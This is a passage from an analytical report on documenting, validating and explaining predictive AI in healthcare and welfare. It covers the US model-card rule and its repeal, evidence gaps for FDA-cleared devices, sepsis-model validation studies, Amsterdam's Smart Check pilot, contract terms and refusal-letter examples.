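The most useful official format for deployers came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the US agency that certifies health-record software. Certification is voluntary, but Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a law firm's briefing, reports that more than 96% of hospitals use certified products. Under ONC's HTI-1 rule, certified software that came with a predictive tool had to show users 31 "source attributes" from January 2025. The regulation groups them under nine headings:

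| Heading | Number | What the developer had to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Developer and contact; funding source; the value the tool produces; the type of output |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients and users; the tool's role in the decision |
| Cautioned use | 2 | Tasks, settings or populations to avoid; known risks and limitations |
| Development | 4 | Criteria for including patients in the training data; use of race, sex, age and similar inputs; demographic make-up; relevance to the intended setting |
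| Fairness process | 2 | How the developer sought fair output; how it managed bias |
| External validation | 4 | Where testing on outside data took place; who did it; demographic make-up; method |
| Performance | 5 | Validity and fairness on data from the training source; both again on outside data; references to studies of patient outcomes |
| Ongoing maintenance | 4 | How and how often the developer checks validity and fairness; local results for each |
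| Updates | 2 | How and how often the developer updates the tool; how often it corrects performance problems |

This covers most of what a buyer needs, including funding, but the form had gaps. Developers could mark the attributes on external validation, patient outcomes and updates as unavailable, so a complete card could still contain no outside evidence. They did not have to explain under the output heading how they had identified the target in past records. They also did not have to complete cards for tools that hospitals bought elsewhere and added to the software themselves.

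HTI-1 also required developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association, describes a public summary of each developer's risk management, available through a link and reviewed every year. Developers had to keep more detailed documents for each tool and give them to ONC on request. The software also had to let selected users edit the attributes and export staff feedback on the tools.

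### How complete the documents are

Lin and colleagues read the FDA's public documents for 691 AI devices cleared between 1995 and July 2023, nearly 97% of them by the 510(k) route. They recorded whether each device's summary contained certain basic facts:

| Information | Share of the 691 devices reporting it |
|---|---|
| Study design | 53.3% |
| Sample size | 46.7% |
| Results of a safety assessment | 28.2% |
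| Sensitivity (the share of true cases the device finds) | 24.0% |
| Number of test sites | 18.4% |
| Assessment of bias | 8.7% |
| Share of positive results that are correct | 6.2% |
| Demographics of the people in the study | 4.5% |
| Patient outcomes, such as survival | Under 1% |

The summaries reported a randomised trial for only six devices. The median sample size, where given, was 300, which left a wide margin of error in the sepsis example above. Some manufacturers deliberately include more patients with the condition, which narrows the margin of error for sensitivity but makes the test group less like the patients on an ordinary ward.

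The share of devices with a reported bias assessment rose from 2.5% before 2021 to 19.3% from 2021 on. But the share reporting safety assessment results fell from 36.8% to 13.4%, and the share with a peer-reviewed publication fell from 43.7% to 31.9%. Researchers had less time to publish on the newer devices, which may explain part of the fall in publications. The shorter time cannot explain the fall in safety results, because manufacturers write the summary at the time of clearance.

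These figures cover only public information. A manufacturer may have given the FDA much more, and may give a hospital more under a confidentiality agreement. Three-quarters of the devices are also for radiology, where missing demographic data matter less for software that sharpens a scan than for software that diagnoses a disease. Even so, a hospital comparing products before it contacts any sellers will often find no sensitivity figure.

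The EU publishes no comparable summary for most medical software, so researchers have had to rely mainly on what providers publish. In *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024) used 55 questions about development, testing, ethics and limits to score the public documents for each of 14 radiology products certified for sale in the EU. The scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%, and the documents often lacked information on training data and limitations. All the products met the same legal requirements, so the spread suggests that providers could publish more if buyers insisted.

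Scientific publications provide some of the missing information. Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021) found no peer-reviewed evidence for 64 of 100 radiology AI products on the European market. In a follow-up, Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) found such evidence for about two-thirds of 173 products. Even when a product has published evidence, only local validation can test whether it will work at a particular hospital.

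### The end of the federal model card

ONC's HTI-5 rule abolishes the 31 attributes. The agency, then called ASTP/ONC, proposed in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025) to remove 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revise seven. It released the final rule on 26 October 2026. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the rule removes only 14 criteria and revises seven. ONC thus dropped more than half of the planned removals but went ahead with the one on model cards.

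Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, lists three changes for predictive tools:

- Certified software no longer has to show source attributes or let users edit them.
- Developers no longer have to manage the risks of these tools as a condition of certification.
- Developers no longer have to keep reviewing and updating their risk practices and source attributes.

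According to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for three instructions that take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers may still publish model cards voluntarily.

ONC's main reason was that clinicians did not use the cards. In the proposal, it wrote that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed an attribute. Software developers had told it that most clinicians lack the time or the technical background. This is plausible, since a nurse answering an alert is unlikely to stop and read about training data. But ONC had little evidence. The cards had been in use for less than a year when it wrote the proposal, and HTI-1 did not make developers publish how often anyone opened them. The claim about clinicians came from the EHR Association, which represents the companies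 that had to produce the cards, in a letter dated less than four months after that duty began. The EHR Association (2026) said it was pleased that the final rule adopted a number of its recommendations.

ONC also argued that the benefits had not appeared. When it wrote HTI-1, it estimated that better information would lead hospitals to choose more sensitive sepsis models and save up to $3 billion over ten years. It later found no research showing that the cards had improved anyone's choice. That criticism is fair, but a year or so of use could not have tested the estimate, because hospitals do not replace such tools every year.

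ONC expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion in perpetuity, or about $108 million a year, but this total does not show what the model cards cost. The estimate was $1.53 billion when ONC planned to remove 34 criteria, so either removing the 20 it later decided to keep would have added little to the savings or its method changed. In the proposal, ONC counted savings to developers but put no value on what hospitals would lose, so the figure cannot show that the cards cost more than they were worth.

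Nonalgorithmic reports ONC's final argument that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Those only partly overlap with ONC's requirements. Many decision-support tools in health-record software fall outside FDA device review, and a buyer cannot learn from a nondiscrimination rule how accurate a tool is. Where the FDA does review a tool, the study of 691 devices shows how little its public summary may contain. Developers had a stronger complaint, that certified software faced duties that other companies selling similar AI did not. ONC replied that it lacked the power to treat them all alike. The unfairness was real, but Congress could also fix it by extending the duties to those other companies.

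Politics also played a part. In January 2025, President Trump told agencies to review actions taken under President Biden's AI order and, where appropriate, rescind those that conflicted with a policy of American AI dominance. ONC cited this instruction but noted that it had proposed the model cards more than six months before Biden issued his order.

A large majority of public comments opposed removing the model card requirement, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some commenters said the cards were mainly for the hospital staff who govern, buy and check the safety of AI tools, rather than for bedside clinicians. ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but removed the requirement.

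The commenters are right about the audience, because a committee choosing a sepsis tool can use a validation report that a nurse has no time to read. But they, too, seem not to have counted the committees that had rejected or changed a tool because of a card. ONC could have asked hospitals for such cases before deciding. It could also have dropped the bedside display but kept a duty to give the document to the buyer, which would have addressed its own complaint about clinicians while giving up less.

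### Contract terms that replace the rule

From 28 December, a US hospital will often get this information only if its contract requires it. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into the purchase agreement and requiring them again with every model update. The draft terms below include both requirements and fill the gaps in the federal form. Their time limits are starting points for negotiation.

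1. Before signature, the Provider will complete Schedule A. Schedule A contains the 31 HTI-1 source attributes, the exact outcome the model predicts, how the Provider identified that outcome in its data, and how the Provider earns money from the system's use. Where the Provider cannot answer, it will write "not known" and give the reason.
2. The Provider will supply the test reports behind Schedule A. These will state the number of true and false positives and negatives at the recommended threshold, overall and by age, sex and ethnicity, with 95% confidence intervals. They will also state where and when testing took place, and who carried it out and paid for it.
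3. The Provider warrants that Schedule A is accurate, and will correct any error within 10 working days of discovering it.
4. "Update" means any change to the model, its inputs, its instructions, its threshold or a third-party component that could change the output for the same person.
5. At least 60 days before an Update, the Provider will give the Hospital written notice, a revised Schedule A, and results for the old and new versions on the same test data. The Hospital may test both versions and may postpone the Update by up to 90 days. The Provider will keep the old version available for 90 days after the Update.
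6. If an urgent safety or security fix makes advance notice impossible, the Provider will notify the Hospital within 24 hours and supply the documents in term 5 within 10 working days.
7. The Provider will notify the Hospital within five working days of learning of any failure, at any customer's site, that could harm patients.
8. The Provider will record the version number with every output, and will let the Hospital export inputs, outputs and version numbers.
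9. The Hospital may share Schedule A and the test reports with its staff, patients, regulators and independent auditors. The Provider may not treat performance results as confidential.
10. If the Provider breaches any of these terms, the Hospital may switch the system off and withhold its fees. If the Provider has not remedied the breach within 30 days, the Hospital may end the contract without penalty.

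The definition of "Update" matters most. A provider may see the alert threshold as a setting and a change to it as something other than a new version, but lowering it can double the number of alerts on a ward overnight. The mention of third-party components covers products built on another company's language model, which can change even if the seller does nothing. Some providers run a single version for all their customers and will refuse to postpone an Update. In that case, the hospital should insist on the notice and the comparison of versions, so that it can retest the tool or switch it off in time.

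An agency can use the same terms with "claimants" in place of "patients". Public buyers in the EU can start from the model contract clauses for high-risk AI that the European Commission has made available, and add the parts of the Annex IV file they need.

Contracts serve small hospitals less well than the federal rule did. Under HTI-1, a small rural hospital received the same card as a large teaching hospital. Now each has to bargain, and the small hospital has less leverage and fewer staff to read the result. Hospitals that buy through a purchasing group can ask the group to attach the same schedule to all its contracts.

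Existing contracts will rarely contain such terms, and many will run for years. Hospitals with these contracts should save a dated copy of every model card in their record software before 28 December, since developers may take the cards down after that. Hospitals can then compare what the developer stated with how the tool performs, and have a basis for asking what has changed.

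## Testing whether the documented claims hold in local use

Local validation works best when it starts with cheap tests that put nobody at risk and ends with expensive ones that change people's care. Before each step, the deployer should write down what result would make it stop.

| Step | What the deployer does | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the outcome | Compares what the model predicts with the decision staff have to make | A model that predicts spending or staff behaviour instead of need | Whether the predictions are accurate |
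| Test on past data | Runs the model on its own old records | Accuracy, overall and by group | Whether live data arrive in time and in the same form |
| Run silently | Runs the model on current cases but hides the output from staff | Late scores, broken data feeds, the number of alerts | How staff will react |
| Pilot | Lets a few teams use the output | Workload, overrides, unexpected errors | Whether people end up better off |
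| Controlled trial | Assigns people or wards at random to care with or without the system | Benefit or harm | Whether the benefit lasts |

### The measures

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it leaves unflagged. A nurse who receives an alert needs a different figure, the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are right. It also depends on prevalence, the share of people who have the condition:

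positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose two hospitals each admit 10,000 patients and use the same sepsis tool, which has a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%. Sepsis develops in 7% of patients at one hospital and 2% at the other.

| | 7% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 700 | 200 |
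| Correct alerts (33% of them) | 231 | 66 |
| Missed cases | 469 | 134 |
| Patients without sepsis | 9,300 | 9,800 |
| False alerts (17% of them) | 1,581 | 1,666 |
| All alerts | 1,812 | 1,732 |
| Positive predictive value | 12.7% | 3.8% |

Staff at both hospitals answer about the same number of alerts, but they find one patient with sepsis for every eight alerts at the first hospital and one for every 26 at the second. The tool's usefulness therefore differs greatly between the two hospitals, even though the same model card is accurate for both.

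Providers sometimes advertise the negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who do not have the condition. At the first hospital it is 94.3%, only slightly higher than the 93% of all patients there who do not have sepsis.

Calibration is how closely predicted risks match actual outcomes. If a well-calibrated model assigns each of 100 patients a 20% risk of sepsis, about 20 of them develop it. Calibration matters whenever staff read a score as a probability.

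Researchers also report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every patient's predicted risk would make a calibrated model miscalibrated without changing its AUROC. It also doesn't show how many alerts a ward should expect.

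### Checking the predicted outcome

A tester can calculate all these measures correctly but use the wrong outcome. The best-known example is a tool that predicted patients' future costs instead of their medical need. Obermeyer and colleagues could study it in unusual detail because they had its inputs, scores and target, as well as the patients' health records. They compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for a programme of extra care, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

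The tool was badly skewed when judged by health, although it looked fair when judged by cost. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. The researchers then simulated a fair cut-off by replacing healthier white patients above it with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

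They also trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target. When the target was total cost, 14.1% of the highest-risk group was Black, compared with 26.7% when the target was chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The second model was worse at finding expensive patients, since its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%. A hospital that mainly wants to save money might accept the cost model for that reason, but it should then state that purpose.

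Human review corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those doctors enrolled, compared with an expected 18.3% if enrolment had depended on the score alone. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have raised the share to 26.9%. A deployer that relies on staff to correct for a poorly chosen prediction target should test whether they do.

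The known remedy is to retrain the algorithm on a combination of health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%, according to HealthExec. Later researchers have worked on finding the problem sooner. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that identified the biased target in similar data from a sample of 1,024 patients. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how the choice of inputs affects who gets help when the target is a proxy, and warns that adding more inputs can make matters worse. A hospital can do a simpler check without seeing any code, by taking patients with similar scores and comparing a direct measure of need between groups.

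### Testing on past local data

A test of the Epic Sepsis Model shows what hospitals can learn from past records. Epic is the largest US supplier of hospital record software, and hundreds of hospitals were using the model before independent researchers published a test of it. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers applied it to records of 38,455 hospitalisations at their hospital from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or about 7%.

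Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported that the model's AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic's documents gave 0.76 to 0.83. At the hospital's chosen threshold, sensitivity was 33%, specificity 83% and positive predictive value 12%. The model alerted on 18% of all hospitalised patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Of the patients with sepsis, it flagged only 183 (7%) whom doctors had not already given timely antibiotics.

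Much of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified past cases from billing codes and set the start of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. The model had learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise as sepsis and when they would do so.

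Epic replied that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do first, and that their threshold was low, suited to a team willing to accept more false alerts to catch more patients. The tuning objection is fair, but the threshold objection is weak because raising the threshold would have reduced false alerts only by missing even more patients, and the AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. Epic also said that customers could already see the formula and accuracy figures. If so, the hospitals had the disclosure but still needed to test whether the figures held for their own patients.

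The 2021 figures no longer describe Epic's current product. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can train on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. It beat the original at every site, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. The researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of cases:

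| Site | Patients with sepsis | Threshold score | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% | 20.0% |

The threshold varied so much between hospitals that one could not safely copy another's. Emory's threshold of 37 would catch well under 60% of cases at Michigan. MetroHealth had the lowest prevalence but a better positive predictive value than Michigan, because the model's specificity was much higher at MetroHealth. The worked example above held specificity constant, but in practice it also changes with the patients. The model did worse at the two sites that were purely specialist referral centres, where patients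 are more complex.

On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour of care if the patient had no blood count yet, and they left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour. At Michigan, these patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases. Catching 60% of the remaining 69.9% means catching about 42% of all cases. A hospital that plans staffing around "60% sensitivity" would overestimate how many cases it will be warned about.

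Newer versions also reach hospitals slowly. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first, four years after the Michigan results appeared. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the original version did even worse in two county emergency departments, with a sensitivity of 14.7% and a median warning time of zero minutes.

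### Running the system silently

Historical records can hide delays that occur in live use. For example, a laboratory result may be stamped with the time the blood was drawn, although the model could not have seen the result until an hour later. Running the system silently, on live data but without showing staff its outputs, reveals such delays.

Running a tool silently also keeps its alerts from affecting the test results. Once staff see alerts, they order more blood cultures and antibiotics, and the standard research definition of sepsis, which Wong and colleagues used, counts those orders as evidence of suspected infection. The orders an alert prompts can therefore make it appear correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, since they tested the new version after it had gone live. They found no rise in recorded sepsis, which is reassuring. They would have preferred to run both versions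 silently, but the sites depended on sepsis alerts for patient care, so only the old version ran in the background after the switch. A hospital replacing a tool could run the new version silently while the old one still produces the alerts.

The tester must decide in advance what counts as one prediction, because the choice changes the results. The Epic model calculates a score every 15 minutes. When results are counted by hospital stay, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients at the four sites had sepsis. When each score is counted separately, staff would have to check 21 to 35 high scores to find one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. The per-stay figure suits a daily watchlist, while the per-score figure is closer to what a nurse experiences if every high score sets off an alert. In the researchers' simulation, suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours considerably reduced the number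 of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false.

The main drawback of silent running is the time it takes. A hospital with 500 admissions a month and 2% prevalence sees ten cases a month, so it needs ten months to collect 100. Even then, a measured sensitivity of 80% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 87%. For rare conditions, the test on past data must supply most of the evidence on accuracy, while a few weeks of silent running can check the data feeds and the number of alerts. The hospital should also decide beforehand whether anyone will monitor the hidden scores, because a patient may deteriorate while the system is correctly predicting it.

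### Piloting with users: Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built Smart Check to identify welfare applications that should be investigated for error or fraud. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reconstructed its history in a joint 2025 investigation. The city did much of what critics of earlier Dutch systems had asked for. It described the system in its public algorithm register and chose a type of model whose workings people can read directly. The model used 15 inputs, such as earlier benefit applications and the applicant's assets, but not nationality or gender. The city also took advice from outside, including from consultants and its Participation Council, which represents people on benefits and opposed the project.

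In tests on past data, the first version wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. The developers reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted for more than others, and the gap largely disappeared. In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on real applications. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. The city ended the project that November.

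The past data were a poor guide because the city knew the truth only about people it had investigated, a limitation most fraud models share. Caseworkers had chosen those people because they looked suspicious, so new applicants are a different population. A correction that balances errors in the old files may not balance them in the new ones.

Some of the new bias may have been due to chance, because pilots are short and each group in them is small. Suppose a pilot wrongly flags 40 of 400 men and 56 of 400 women whose applications are in order. The gap is four percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 8.5 points. A city could reasonably extend such a pilot to find out whether the gap is real. Amsterdam had less reason to do so, because the model was also no more accurate than the city's own staff.

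That comparison with caseworkers is the part most worth copying. Without it, the city could have kept adjusting the model for fairness and never learned that the model had little to offer. Publication and advice helped outsiders question the design, but only the pilot produced the evidence that led the city to stop. The pilot did not resolve the council's more basic objection, that the city should not treat applicants as suspects, because no error rate can settle that question.

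### When to run a controlled trial

An accurate tool may still not help anyone. Doctors may already know what the alert tells them, or they may give unnecessary antibiotics to the many patients with false alerts. A trial tests the tool together with how staff respond to it. Yasir Tarabichi led a randomised trial in an emergency department that sent sepsis warnings to pharmacists as well as doctors, and patients received antibiotics sooner. A hospital that adopted the software without involving pharmacists could not count on the same result.

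Trials that measure survival need very large numbers of patients. Suppose 10% of sepsis patients die and a tool could reduce this to 8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a trial needs about 3,200 sepsis patients in each group. If 2% of admitted patients have sepsis, each group requires about 160,000 admissions, far more than a single hospital could provide. A trial is worth this effort when the system steers treatment for serious illness and many hospitals use it, but a pilot is enough for software that sorts appointment letters.

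Few AI devices have had such a trial. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for evidence on every AI device the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 (2.5%) to a registered trial and found posted results for 12. Only three trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or ability to function. They found registered trials for only three of the 1,059 radiology devices.

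The title overstates what the method can show. The researchers found trials mainly through registration numbers in the FDA's summaries and did not systematically look for unregistered studies, so they could easily have missed tests that a hospital or university ran after clearance. They also did not compare these devices with ones that don't use AI. The count of three is therefore a minimum, but the true number would have to be a hundred times higher for even a quarter of the devices to have been through such a test.

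Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, reported that 505 (55.9%) of the 903 devices listed by August 2024 had a clinical performance study. This seems to conflict with the earlier figure because the two teams counted different things. A study of how well software reads 200 stored scans qualifies for this count but usually not for the earlier one. Only 12 of the 505 studies were randomised, and for 259 the public documents did not give the design. Results by sex were available for 28.7% of the studies and by age for 23.2%. Other researchers have found similar gaps in device summaries.

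In the same data, manufacturers had recalled 2.6% of the devices with a reported clinical study and 7.8% of those whose documents said that no clinical study had taken place. Testing before sale may have prevented some recalls. Hardware may also explain the difference, because devices that include it had a recall rate of 12.1%, against 2.1% for pure software, and may be less likely to get a clinical study. The comparison can't separate the two explanations.

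Abulibdeh and colleagues propose three stages of evidence: tests on varied past data before clearance, then a study of at least 500 people in real clinical use, then a trial of at least 2,000 people measuring outcomes that matter to patients. The order is sensible and close to the local sequence above, but the fixed sample sizes are less sensible. A trial of 2,000 sepsis patients could reliably detect a fall in the death rate from 10% to about 6.5%, but most alerts are unlikely to reduce deaths that much.

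### How many hospitals test

Published figures on local testing in the US look contradictory. Healthcare Dive reported from a study in Health Affairs that 61% of hospitals using predictive models in 2023 had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% for bias. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, give much higher rates from the same annual survey. The difference is mostly in how many models a hospital had to test to count:

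| Hospitals using predictive AI that tested it | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| For accuracy, at least some models | 80% | 82% |
| For accuracy, all or most models | 63% | 71% |
| For bias, at least some models | 73% | 74% |
| For bias, all or most models | 44% | 57% |

The stricter rows are more useful, because the looser ones count a hospital that tested only one model out of ten. The stricter rows show real progress in a year, but they rely on hospitals' own reports, and only about half of the hospitals invited replied. In 2024, 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital had tested for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether it had tested for bias. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's IT. If that person doesn't know whether a test was done, the people who decide whether to keep the model probably haven't seen the results of any test.

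The figures also don't measure how good the tests were. The survey question, as described in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, was what proportion of models the hospital had evaluated on its own data, so a check of 50 records counts the same as a year of silent running. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports from the 2025 survey that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI and 77% used generative AI, which mostly drafts notes and messages. It does not report how many hospitals tested their generative AI. Such tools have no single threshold or score, so a hospital has to have clinicians mark the errors in a sample of drafts, which takes more staff time than running a script.

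Hospitals tested more if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger system or built their own models, according to Healthcare Dive.

### Shared assurance laboratories

An assurance laboratory would test a product once, on data from several hospitals, and give the results to every buyer. Nigam Shah, a data scientist at Stanford, and colleagues proposed a national network of these laboratories in the medical journal JAMA in late 2023. The Coalition for Health AI, a group of hospital systems and technology companies, took up the idea.

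The case for these laboratories is strong where organisations have little capacity to run their own tests. If all 95 organisations with the second Epic model ran a full test, they would repeat much of the same work, while a small independent hospital might run none. A laboratory could also hold data that the provider has never seen, which would make it harder to tune a product to the test. Fierce Healthcare reports that doctors who commented on the 2021 Epic study expected the need to grow, warning that hospitals may be unable to validate more complex models themselves.

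Cost is the obvious objection. If providers pay, a fee that is trivial for Epic is a serious expense for a start-up, and it is due again with every update. If hospitals pay, the small ones that need the service most can least afford it. Public funding would solve this, but it would make the network depend on political support.

Conflicts of interest are harder to solve. A laboratory funded by providers' fees has a reason to keep them happy. Most organisations with enough data and expertise to run a laboratory are large academic hospitals, and many of these develop AI themselves or partner with companies that do. In 2024, some Republican members of Congress objected that large companies in the coalition could influence how their smaller competitors' products were judged. Rules could reduce these risks by barring laboratories from testing products in which they have a stake, requiring them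 to publish every result, including failures, and preventing providers from choosing the laboratory. Without such rules, a certificate could do harm, because hospitals would take it as a reason to skip their own tests.

Even an honest laboratory cannot replace the local steps. The four sites in the Epic study needed thresholds ranging from 14 to 37 for the same model, so no single recommended setting would have suited them all. A laboratory is best placed to check the outcome, run the large tests on past data and organise trials, but the hospital then needs a much smaller test of its own.

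One such test needs no diagnoses. A hospital can use the laboratory's sensitivity and specificity and its own prevalence to calculate how many alerts to expect. If sensitivity is 33%, specificity is 83% and prevalence is 2%, the tool should flag about 17% of patients. If it flags 30% during a month of silent running, either the patients are different or a data feed is broken, and the hospital should find out which before nurses start seeing alerts.

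## Telling patients, applicants and staff what the system did

Even a well-tested system gets some cases wrong, and the affected person often knows something the deployer doesn't. For example, an agency's system may count a payment into a claimant's account as wages when she knows it was a loan. She can correct the mistake only if the agency tells her what the system did.

That takes three separate messages, which organisations often merge into one vague line about using AI.

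| Message | Who should get it, and when | Usable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of use | Everyone the system assesses, before or at first contact | "We use a computer program to estimate your income from your bank statements." |
| Explanation of this decision | Anyone the decision goes against, in the decision letter; others on request | "The program counted €400 a month as wages. Without it, you would have qualified." |
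| How to contest it | The same people, in the same letter | "Call us by 14 April. A different caseworker will check and can change the decision." |

These timings are good practice, but the law often requires less. The wording should name the task the system performs, since "we use AI" could mean anything from a spelling checker to a fraud score. It also shouldn't imply a choice people don't have. A form asking patients to "agree" to a sepsis tool is misleading if they can't opt out of it.

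### Two ways to refuse a benefit

Here is a weak refusal letter from an imaginary agency:

> We have refused your application for housing support because you did not meet the eligibility criteria. We use technology, including artificial intelligence, to process applications fairly and efficiently. Our staff oversee all decisions. You may request a review under the applicable regulations. Our website has more information.

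A stronger letter about the same case might read:

> We have refused your 3 March application for housing support. The income limit for a household of two is €1,900 a month, and we calculated your income as €2,140. A computer program (an AI system) estimated your income from your bank statements and counted €400 a month from R. Jansen as wages. Without that payment, your income would be €1,740 and you would have qualified. Our caseworker M. de Boer read the estimate and made the decision, but she did not check what the payment was for. If the €400 is not wages, for example because it is a loan or a share of a bill, please tell us. A short note from R. Jansen is enough. You can contest the decision for any reason by calling, writing or visiting our office by 14 April. A different caseworker will look at your case and can change the decision. You can also ask for the program's full list of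 your payments. The advice centre next to our office will help you free of charge.

The claimant cannot tell from the weak letter what to dispute, but an inspector using a checklist could still pass it because it mentions AI, a reason and a review.

The most useful sentence in the strong letter states what would have changed the result. To write it truthfully, the agency has to rerun the calculation without the payment. It also has to check for other grounds of refusal, or the claimant may fix one problem and then be refused for another. The sentence about the caseworker is uncomfortable to send, and an agency that wants to avoid sending it should have her check the payment.

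This format works best when a decision depends on a few facts that people recognise. A fraud score built from hundreds of inputs may have no such short explanation, which is a good reason not to refuse someone a benefit because of the score. Before using any template, an agency can give it to ten claimants and ask them what the agency decided, which fact mattered most and what they would do next.

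### What the law requires

| Rule | Who must tell whom | What they must say | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(11) | Deployers of Annex III systems that make or assist decisions about people must tell those people | That they are subject to the system | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 26(7) | Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives | That they will be subject to a high-risk system at work, before its use begins | Applies from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
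| AI Act, Article 50(1) | Providers must design chatbots and similar systems to inform users | That they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployers of most Annex III systems must answer people who consider themselves harmed by a significant decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | In force since 2 August 2026, but hard to use yet |
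| EU data protection law, as interpreted in C-203/22 | Organisations that make automated decisions must answer the people concerned | How they actually used the person's data | In force |
| California AB 3030 | Clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices must tell patients | That generative AI produced a clinical message, and how to reach a person | In force since 1 January 2025 |
| Texas SB 1188 | Health practitioners must tell patients | That they use AI for diagnosis | In force since 1 September 2025 |
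| Texas HB 149 | State agencies must tell consumers, and health care providers must tell patients | That they are interacting with AI, or that AI plays a part in their care | In force since 1 January 2026 |

Article 26(11) requires only notice that a system is in use. It sets no deadline for the notice and doesn't require reasons or instructions for contesting a decision (European Commission, *Article 26*). It also covers only systems listed in Annex III, so a hospital whose sepsis tool is high-risk purely as a medical device has no duty under this article to tell patients about it. Applicants for benefits may wait a long time for notice, because the grace period for existing public-sector systems runs until August 2030.

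Article 50 already applies, but it is narrow. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the chatbot duty covers two-way exchanges in which the AI communicates directly with a person. The duty does not cover systems that work only in the background, such as a program that scores applications. Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

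Article 86 comes closest to requiring a usable explanation. It requires a "clear and meaningful" explanation for people facing decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, unless EU or national law makes an exception (European Commission, *Article 86*). *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the consumer federation BEUC, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. This is a sensible reading, although Article 86 doesn't mention challenges.

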